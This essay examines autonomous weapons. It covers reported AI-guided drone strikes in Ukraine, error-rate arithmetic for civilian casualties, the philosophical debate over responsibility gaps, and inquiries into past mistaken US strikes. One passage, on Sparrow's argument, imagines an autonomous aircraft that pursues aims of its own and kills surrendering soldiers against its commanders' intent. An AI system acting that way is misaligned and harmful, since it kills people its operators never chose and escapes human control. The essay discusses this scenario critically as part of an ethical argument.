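Suppose the air force in the invented strike sends an autonomous drone to hunt for the militia's trucks across the district, instead of a pilot to bomb a house. The minister still decides that the militia is the enemy, the analyst still reports where it operates, the commander still gives the order and the lawyer still reviews it. Only the pilot's job is gone, but the other four must now finish their work before the launch, without knowing which truck the drone will hit.

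### Which decisions move

Political leaders still name the enemy, and commanders still write the rules and give the orders, but they now have to express these decisions in terms of what a sensor can detect. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon attacks when the readings match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. In practice, the order becomes a target category, an area and a time limit. The drone might be ordered to attack pickup trucks that carry a heavy gun, within an area of six square kilometres, until four in the morning.

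Much of what passes down a chain of command is hard to express as something a sensor can detect. A camera can't establish a person's status, because membership of an armed group isn't visible. It can record conduct, but somebody or something still has to judge what the conduct means. The ICRC sees a similar problem with objects. A warship is military by nature and can be recognised as such, but a lorry that fighters are using looks like any other lorry. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator who could intervene.

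Somebody also has to set the threshold for an attack. Recognition software generally scores how closely an object matches a target, and the weapon attacks when the score passes the threshold. If the threshold is low, the weapon will attack more of the militia's trucks but also more of the farmers' trucks. Whoever sets it is therefore deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable. A commander would normally expect to make that decision, but an engineer may already have made it at the factory.

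A crew would recognise the particular target, check for civilians who have just arrived, and call off the attack if necessary. The American pilots over Kunduz in 2009, for example, could suggest scattering the crowd before they bombed. When a machine selects the target, nobody does these things after the launch. The software recognises the target, but it checks for civilians or calls off the attack only if its designers provided for that. A drone trained to find gun trucks will not detect children beside one unless its designers also trained it to detect people.

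In the ICRC's view, people still have to make the legal judgment. Commanders can't know which strike the weapon will make, so they must assess every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. That seems right, since a commander could assess all the possible strikes on warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, but could hardly do so for all the trucks in a town.

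It is fair to object that many ordinary attacks have no last check either. The sailors who launched the Tomahawks at Minab could not see the school. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts would even require weapons to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. A missile that could recognise a playground and break off its attack might have spared the children at Minab. This supports using software to cancel attacks on targets people have chosen, but it does not show that software should choose the target.

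### A mine, a homing missile and a loitering munition

Mines have selected their own victims for well over a century. An anti-vehicle mine reacts to weight, so a bus can set it off as easily as a tank. The soldiers who lay it choose the place, and anything heavy enough counts as a target. They often set no time limit, which is why mines go on killing long after a war ends. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

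A homing missile is far more sophisticated but selects less. A pilot picks out one enemy aircraft, and the missile follows its heat. The missile may chase a decoy flare, but the pilot can still say which aircraft they meant to hit. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has defined. Most AI drones in Ukraine have worked in roughly this way. According to Kramer, a remote pilot selects the target, and the software then handles only the "last mile". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose developers say it can strike by itself once operators have determined the target.

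A loitering munition circles over an area until a target is found, then dives into it. With many models, an operator picks the target from live video. If the software instead classifies what the camera records and attacks whatever fits a target category, people have approved only the category, as they do with a mine. The munition should distinguish targets far better than a mine does, at least among objects like those in its training images. But it can make a mistake anywhere within its range, whereas a mine can only kill where someone buried it.

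Some drones are hard to classify. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software helps pick out a target and lock on to it, and the drone can fly with or without a pilot. The soldiers' description does not make clear whether a Bumblebee flying without a pilot finds its own target or only finishes an attack that a pilot began.

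The Russian and Ukrainian armies both want drones that need no pilot, largely because each jams the other's radio links and hunts the other's pilots. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes that in October 2024 Russian forces captured and executed nine Ukrainian drone operators in the Kursk region. Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and keeps the pilot in control, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. An autonomous drone is most useful where no signal can reach it, which also means that nobody can call it off.

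### Approving a category and an error rate

When a pilot steers a camera drone into a civilian, investigators can question the pilot. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, an analysis by a Ukrainian initiative that documents war crimes, examines what the pilot could see, how long they had to identify the person, and whether they continued the attack after realising the person was a civilian. If the drone selects the target, there is no pilot to answer questions about what they saw and knew. The commander who approved the launch knew what category of target the drone would attack and perhaps its error rate, but not which particular person it would hit.

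An error rate is easy to misread. In a hypothetical area of 1,000 people, 100 are fighters and 900 are civilians. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 90 people, and 5 per cent of the civilians, or 45 people. One in three of the 135 people it flags is therefore a civilian. A commander told only that the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians might have expected one in twenty of those flagged to be civilians.

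Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 people are fighters. With the same error rates, the system flags 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so nearly three in four of the 67 people it flags are civilians.

The ratio of civilians to fighters among the people flagged is 5/90, or 1/18, of the ratio in the area. If the area has nine civilians for each fighter, the machine flags one civilian for every two fighters. If the area has 49 civilians for each fighter, it flags about 2.7 civilians for every fighter.

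Better software can only slowly reduce the share of civilians among the people flagged. In the second example, a system that missed no fighters would still flag 49 civilians alongside the 20 fighters. To bring the civilian share down to one in ten, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. A commander can reduce the share much more by using the system in a different place. In a trench system with 990 fighters and ten civilians, the original software would flag 891 fighters and an average of 0.5 civilians.

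The share of civilians among the people flagged also depends on how long the system runs. If the 100 fighters in the first example stay where they are while another 900 civilians pass through, the system flags 45 more civilians, so half the people it flags are civilians. The main human decision about who will die is therefore where and when to send the weapon, and for how long. Whoever makes that decision needs to know roughly how many fighters and civilians are in the area, and that information can be as out of date as the six-day-old footage of the house.

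The commander is also ignorant in a different way. The commander who ordered the strike on the house expected no civilian deaths and was wrong. Suppose that ten drones each kill a different person, picked at random from the 135 people the system flagged. The chance that all ten are fighters is about 1.5 per cent. A commander who understood the figures would be almost certain that the drones would kill at least one civilian, and would expect them to kill about three, but would not know who those civilians were.

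People make such errors too, as the American drone operators did in Kabul in 2021, and the same arithmetic applies to soldiers at a checkpoint. But ten drones running one program will probably all make the same mistake, which ten soldiers would not. If the program classifies a hoe as a rifle, every farmer with a hoe is in danger from all ten drones. The 5 per cent figure may also hold only in places like those where engineers tested the system.

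The figures may also overstate the system's accuracy, because they treat all 90 of the fighters it flags as lawful targets. Some of them may have surrendered or been badly wounded a minute before the drone arrives, whereas a tank's status seldom changes that quickly. In a working paper for diplomats, the ICRC (2026) warned that weapons aimed at people endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians.

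### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, says its aircraft have killed Russian soldiers without any human direction. He told New Scientist this at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two soldiers died. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The story became public only on 10 June 2026.

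The evidence that the drones were autonomous is Kokhanovskyy's own account. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all," and there was no video either. He also said that his company had not repeated the trial. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as an arms producer's claim. His claim is also hard to check, because drones that send back no video leave no record of what they attacked, so the count of two dead must have come from some other source.

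If the account is accurate, people chose the area, the launch time and a target category so broad that it excluded almost nothing. The drones then found and attacked individuals. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, a description that makes the weapon sound similar to a minefield. Who was killed therefore depended mostly on the choice of area. The risk to civilians is lower on a front line, because nearly everyone there is a fighter. But several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, and a drone that attacks everyone will also attack soldiers who are trying to surrender.

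Many reports called these killings the first by fully autonomous drones, but there may have been earlier ones in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, which could attack without a link to an operator, had pursued retreating fighters there. The panel did not make clear whether the munitions were operating autonomously at the time or had killed anyone.

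### The drone in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them failed to get round a building near a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider names the three people it killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar, one of the researchers who want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover more software, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system.

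The case for autonomy is much stronger here than at Bakhmut. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a point-by-point summary of Kramer's report, lists the evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. According to Ukrainian officials, the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which types of target it could recognise.

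Ukrainian officials had described these drones before citing them to explain the three deaths. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, reported a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026). Two days later, Zakharchenko reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) that Russia was deploying them in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia.

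But most of this shows only that nobody was steering the drone. A drone flying to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars, and The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. The evidence that the drone could select a target is the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian side's description. Meduza points out that the wreckage Kramer's colleagues photographed came from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. That drone could probably select a target by itself, but it is less certain that it had begun to do so when it hit the wall.

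Accounts also differ on what people had already decided. In Kramer's version, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and once nearby it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, from the objects it had been trained to recognise. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that operators programmed it to destroy the propane tanks. According to the summary of ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, even the decision to strike the station was the computer's. The article itself follows Kramer in saying that people chose the station, so the summary is probably just loosely worded.

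| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | People chose a stretch of the front | People chose one petrol station |
| Time of launch | People chose it | People chose it |
| Type of target | People chose everything in the area | People chose propane tanks (Castellanos-Jankiewicz), or the drone chose them from the types it could recognise (Kramer) |
| Particular target | The drones chose it | The drone was to choose it, probably a tank |
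| Calling off the attack | No person could | No person could |

The difference between Kramer and Castellanos-Jankiewicz could determine whether this weapon was semi-autonomous or autonomous. Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, and the propane tanks at one named petrol station closely fit that description. If the drone could select anything at the station that matched its training, it was autonomous. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon would probably cover the drone in either case, because a match with a general profile would trigger the attack.

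Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone didn't select the victims either. If the reports are right, it was heading for a tank and flew into a wall. The deaths came from bad navigation, after people had decided to attack a petrol station in a city, so they are poor evidence of how well software tells civilians from soldiers. No one was watching as the drone flew. Bubynets was running away when it came down, and a pilot with a camera might have seen her and turned aside.

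## Do autonomous weapons cause deaths for which nobody can be blamed?

Whoever sent a drone to attack a petrol station in central Zaporizhzhia is fairly easy to blame. Philosophers have worried more about cases in which everyone acts carefully and the machine still kills someone it should not have. They were debating such cases years before anyone reported a drone that selected its own human targets.

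### The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, gave the responsibility gap its name in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, was writing about learning machines of every kind, including lifts and toy dogs. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
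2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible if it behaves as specified, and the maker if it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

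In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings. Matthias grants that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines, so society will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

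Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies should not use weapons of this kind. The argument can be set out like this, though Sparrow leaves premise 5 unstated:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, because of its nature, there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold the programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon responsible for the deaths it chooses to cause.
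3. It is unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible for them.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow's main reason for premise 1 is respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents in any war sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that make this normal.

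If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it. Or the weapon may have learned from experience and made a choice the programmers could not predict, much as grown children make choices for which their parents are not responsible. The commander's orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it does. Sparrow thinks the machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer. But a machine that could really suffer would matter morally as much as a soldier does, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

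Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers it knows have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want revenge for other robots. No drone reported in Ukraine resembles this aircraft. Sparrow compares using a merely unpredictable weapon to firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. By that reasoning, people were responsible for the deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, since nothing suggests that those drones had aims of their own.

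Sparrow's 2007 argument is therefore against a kind of weapon that armies don't yet seem to have. He later suggested that simpler machines might raise the same problem. In a 2016 article quoted in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019), he wrote that a machine might have "sufficient agency, or a simulacrum of such" to interfere with how an operator's intention reaches the target.

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), sorts the debate by whether people think such gaps exist, are new, and can be closed. Oimann sets aside easy cases, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians. In the hard cases, the weapon does harm that no human caused intentionally or carelessly. Few of Sparrow's critics blame the machine itself. Most reject premise 3, about the commander.

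### What the commander controls

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape an adult's control but not mature enough to deserve blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison instead supports the conclusion that someone can be blamed. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, perhaps nobody was fully responsible, if their parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is plainly responsible for the killings those children committed, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it.

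This is a good answer for a machine that nobody has tested properly. But if a weapon has passed every reasonable test, sending it may not be negligent, whereas Kony knew roughly what the children would do.

Himmelreich's reply covers that harder case. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without the order. Suppose the air force's drone, sent to hunt for the militia's gun trucks, destroys a farmer's truck. The commander did not control the destruction of that truck, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led the drone to another truck or to none. But the commander did control whether a drone was putting trucks at risk, and Himmelreich argues that this is enough for the commander to be responsible.

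Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer can't choose which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. The killer wants someone dead, though, while the commander never wanted to hit a farmer. So Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and one of the rangers die. The head of the team has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was the right decision.

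Sparrow's best answer is that explaining a decision is different from being to blame for a death. Himmelreich agrees, and says whether a commander deserves blame depends on the evidence available and on whether the decision was negligent or reckless. If the tests were good and the order was careful, the commander can explain the launch, but nobody is to blame for the farmer's death. A pilot who attacked the truck out of spite would be to blame.

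However, this answer shows that Sparrow's own argument is ambiguous. If "responsible" means blameworthy, premise 1 is too strong, because artillery regularly kills people through nobody's fault and Sparrow does not want to rule it out. The premise is much more plausible if it means that someone must be answerable for the decision to use deadly force. But then premise 3 looks false, because a commander can answer for launching a drone. Sparrow might insist that the relatives are owed an explanation of why this particular person died, but the commander can only explain why the drone was sent. That is a real loss for the relatives, though an artillery officer can't tell them much more.

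### The rest of the chain of command

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already solves the problem by dividing responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limiting what each may decide alone. If an army uses the machine as one more agent in this hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors are responsible for what it does. In the case of the farmer's truck, the engineers might be responsible for how well the software recognises gun trucks, the commander for choosing where and when to use the drone, and the minister for allowing such drones at all. Schulzke thus rejects the premises about the programmers and the commander, and adds political leaders, whom Sparrow did not consider, to those who might be responsible.

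In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman defends a similar view using a real crime. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private Steven Green and other American soldiers left their post and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. At a mental health screening before the murders, he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and under interests he wrote, "None other than killing Iraqis." Schieman blames both Green and the superiors who kept him on duty although he was clearly incapable of killing only those he was allowed to kill. Commanders who send out a machine with the same incapacity would be to blame in the same way. Schieman expects autonomous weapons to make commanders' duties heavier by requiring them to understand and foresee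 more.

Green's superiors are to blame because they had warnings. Sparrow could reply that without warnings the superiors would have an excuse, but Green would still be guilty. When a well-tested machine does something terrible without warning, its superiors have the same excuse and there is nobody in Green's position. Schulzke can distribute responsibility across the hierarchy for everything that people in it decided or neglected, but none of them bears the blame that a guilty soldier would have borne.

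Seumas Miller holds analysts, commanders and operators jointly responsible for the drone strikes they carry out together, and he extends this view to autonomous weapons. According to Miller (2025), leaders who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it will behave unpredictably are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller adds that institutions can create new responsibilities. An air force could, for example, make a test officer and a commander jointly responsible for checking that a drone is fit for a particular district, so that they could be blamed if they failed to check.

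Sparrow could reply that giving people a duty doesn't give them the power to carry it out. A test officer can't make an unpredictable weapon predictable. Miller would presumably answer that the officer should then refuse to approve the weapon, which seems right. The new role would close the responsibility gap partly by preventing some drones from being used.

Miller still wants to prohibit weapons that no human can override, mainly because only people can understand moral principles and act on them. He finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design such a weapon when they could give an operator the power to stop it, but the jamming in Ukraine provides a reason.

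### An error rate that leaves nobody to blame

Simpson and Müller argue that the commander is responsible for badly chosen weapons, but they accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault. They deny that this makes the weapons wrong, so they reject premise 1 if it requires someone to blame.

Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and officials inspect it. If it falls because the engineers used too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame. If it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, it might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 attacks on combatants. Governments would have to set the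 level and test weapons against it, engineers would have to build weapons that meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumes. If they all did so, nobody would be to blame for an attack on a non-combatant within that limit.

They set two conditions for such a level. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

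The first condition is meant to make the risk fair as well as small. An army that sends machines removes the danger to its own soldiers but leaves the other side's civilians in some danger. To show when this is acceptable, Simpson and Müller compare ways of protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 would be expected to die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but it is unfair to one million people because it makes them five times less safe. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves ten expected deaths. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the second policy, provided that they make the civilians safer too.

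Whether civilians gain depends on how often the army attacks. Suppose aircrews wrongly hit a civilian vehicle in 10 of every 100 attacks, and drones in only 5. If the army makes three times as many attacks because drones are cheap and no pilot is in danger, it will hit 15 civilian vehicles where it used to hit 10. Civilians are then worse off even though each attack is safer, so the weapon fails Simpson and Müller's test.

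Sparrow could object that licensing a weapon to make a certain number of mistakes makes blameless killing a policy rather than an accident. But the relatives could then ask the official who chose the number to defend it. The proposal's weakness is that it excuses people only if an official has set such a number. Alexander Kokhanovskyy has described the launch near Bakhmut as a trial, and nothing he has said publicly suggests that anyone had set a tolerance level for it. Simpson and Müller, who argue for regulating these weapons rather than banning them, would blame the public authorities for deaths that proper regulation would have prevented.

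### Deciding in advance who will pay

Other replies treat responsibility as something institutions can assign, whether or not anyone deserves blame. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) develops a political version of this idea, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. The paper argues that it is unfair to expect a lieutenant to correct a drone that clears a room faster than a human can follow. The lieutenant's choices also depend heavily on training, doctrine and equipment that others provide. The paper therefore separates the ways of holding someone to account, such as prison, compensation, career damage and public disapproval, and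 assigns each where it is fair and useful. For example, the company that built a faulty drone might pay the victims, while the commander loses a promotion.

To decide what is fair, people would imagine choosing the rules without knowing whether they would be the lieutenant, a general or a company executive. An executive might like a rule that blames only lieutenants, but not if he or she might turn out to be a lieutenant. The paper ends with the example of computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. These simulations indirectly influence what the military buys, but they contain no civilians. Under the proposed scheme, the consultants could no longer expect to escape all the consequences of leaving civilians out.

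These schemes would probably make people more careful, and they would compensate victims without a long search for a culprit. Sparrow objects that punishing an officer who agreed to take the punishment is unfair, because the officer still isn't guilty of anything. The officer's consent weakens this objection, which has little force against compensation or a lost promotion but remains strong against prison. The 2022 paper also asks people to imagine being someone else, but its examples are all people who build, buy or use the weapon. If people also had to imagine being the farmer in the truck, they would probably choose stricter rules.

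In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, Filler argues that any gap in responsibility comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who can lose command after a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep when it happened. He worries that leaders will use software as a "moral car wash", pointing to confidence scores and procedures so that a killing seems technically authorised and no longer their own. He also argues that it can be wrong to refuse a more precise system that would have saved civilians.

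Filler's best argument is that commanders can answer for the risks they accept when they can foresee how a weapon will behave in a given place. If they can't foresee this, they should not use the weapon there and are to blame if they do. This leaves very little room for a gap in responsibility, but a commander may have good reason to think that a weapon is predictable and be wrong. The captain's case doesn't rule this out, since a navy can take away someone's command without showing that they deserve moral blame.

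### Different things called a gap

People disagree partly because they use "gap" for different problems. "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence", a 2021 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes four, all of which could follow from the attack on the farmer's truck.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | Everyone tested and used the drone carefully |
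| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the act to those it affected | Nobody can tell why the software took the truck for a gun truck |
| Public accountability | An official who explains it to the public | The ministry keeps the test results secret |
| Active responsibility | People able and motivated to prevent the harm | The engineers expected the commander to avoid farmland, and the commander expected the software to recognise farm trucks |

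Sparrow's argument is mostly about culpability. The other gaps are often easier to close. For example, a ministry can publish its test results, and an air force can decide who checks for farm trucks. These gaps can also arise without autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's silence about Minab is a failure of public accountability after a strike with ordinary cruise missiles.

In 2016, John Danaher described a different problem, the retribution gap. When someone dies wrongly, people usually want to see a guilty person punished. If a robot did the killing, there may be nobody who deserves punishment, because the robot can't deserve it and the people behind the robot may have done nothing bad enough. Danaher feared that people would then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law, though he also saw an opportunity for those who think that societies punish too much. A better investigation might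 not close this gap, because it is between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. The gap also gives governments a reason to be careful with schemes in which an officer volunteers to take the blame, since an angry public may not care whether that officer did anything wrong.

### Does the machine create the gap?

According to Himmelreich, a responsibility gap exists when something that can't be morally responsible, such as a machine, does something for which nobody is responsible, but a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Imagining a pilot in the drone's place therefore helps us judge whether the drone created a gap when it destroyed the farmer's truck.

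If a pilot in the drone's place would have looked carefully and made an honest mistake, nobody would be to blame whether the pilot or the drone did the killing. The drone creates a gap in blame only if the pilot would have been careless or malicious and nobody who built or sent the drone was.

Suppose that pilots wrongly kill 100 civilians over the course of a war, 20 through carelessness and 80 through honest mistakes. Drones in the same war would kill 60, all through nobody's fault. With drones, the share of deaths with nobody to blame rises from 80 per cent to 100 per cent, but the number of such deaths falls from 80 to 60. It would be strange to prefer the pilots just because some of their victims' relatives would have someone to blame. If the drones killed 90, the choice would be harder, because fewer people would die but ten more would die through nobody's fault. A gap can therefore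 be a real reason against using a weapon without being enough to make the weapon wrong, whereas Sparrow's premise 1 requires it to be enough.

More often, the machine widens a responsibility gap that already existed because many people shared the decision. It adds engineers, testers and people who label training images to the analysts and lawyers already involved. Some of them work for companies, so no officer can discipline them, even if one of them set the drone's threshold for attacking. Oimann thinks people disagree about whether gaps exist partly because they confuse this problem with the gap Matthias described. A thorough investigation can find the small mistakes that many people each made, but in the case Matthias described, investigators could know everything and still find nobody to blame.

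Sometimes an autonomous weapon only reveals a risk that people had already been accepting. Armies rarely record how often their pilots mistake civilians for fighters, but engineers who test a drone can measure how often it makes that mistake. A commander who has read the result can't claim surprise when the drone kills a civilian. Filler adds that software can record which information it used and which options it rejected, often more objectively than people do. But this depends on someone keeping the records, and the drones near Bakhmut sent no data back.

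The clearest new gap in responsibility would come from a machine like Sparrow's, with aims of its own, or from a weapon that passed honest tests and then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. In the second case, ignorance of the fault should be an excuse only the first time. If a drone destroys a farmer's truck because it mistakes an irrigation pipe for a gun barrel, and the air force finds out, the next commander who sends the same software over farmland knows about the fault and can be blamed for ignoring it.

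## Would courts hold anyone to account, and do they now?

A commander who deserves blame for ignoring a known fault may never face a court. Courts have little experience with autonomous weapons, so the best evidence is how prosecutors and military investigators have treated people who killed by mistake. Three American attacks have fairly full public records, unlike the strike on Minab. Together they killed 342 people, and nobody stood trial for any of those deaths.

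### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the mistake through several members of the crew.

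The sailor who checked the aircraft's transponder left his equipment set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and reported an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued this. A second sailor then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed these reports on without checking them. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

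The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily and sent only a civilian code. After a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist studied the case, the investigators suggested that the second sailor had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack he expected.

The inquiry found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, sent the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. The finding of no negligence seems generous, since Crist pointed out that a quick look at the officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

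Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989 over the downing of an Iranian jet, but the two governments settled before the judges ruled (International Court of Justice, 1996). The United States agreed to pay 131.8 million dollars for this and other claims, without admitting liability. The victims' families were to share 61.8 million dollars of it, according to Briscoe in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*.

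### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

The crew of the American gunship that fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 was looking for a building about 400 metres away that insurgents controlled, The Hill reported. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a list of protected sites, and a fault kept them from sending video to their headquarters. Hospital staff telephoned American officers during the attack, but the crew did not learn of the calls in time. They fired for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Investigators called the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist", according to The Recorder (2016).

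They found that some of those involved had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, by then the head of Central Command, said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended it. Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon* (2016) reports that the military disciplined 16 people, with penalties from formal counselling to letters of reprimand. Reprimands can end a military career, but RFE/RL (2016) notes that none faced a court martial. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an international investigation, but the Defense Department refused. A nurse who had lost an eye and an arm received a condolence payment of 3,000 dollars, which he called "insulting", according to WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016).

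### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American intelligence warned of another attack, possibly in a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August drone operators followed a white Corolla carrying the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, and thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. Their missile killed him and nine members of his family. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had identified Ahmadi.

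The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November that the team had interpreted what it saw to fit its expectations, and that communication had broken down. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He found no violation of the law. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation that no one be punished.

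### Why careless mistakes are seldom war crimes

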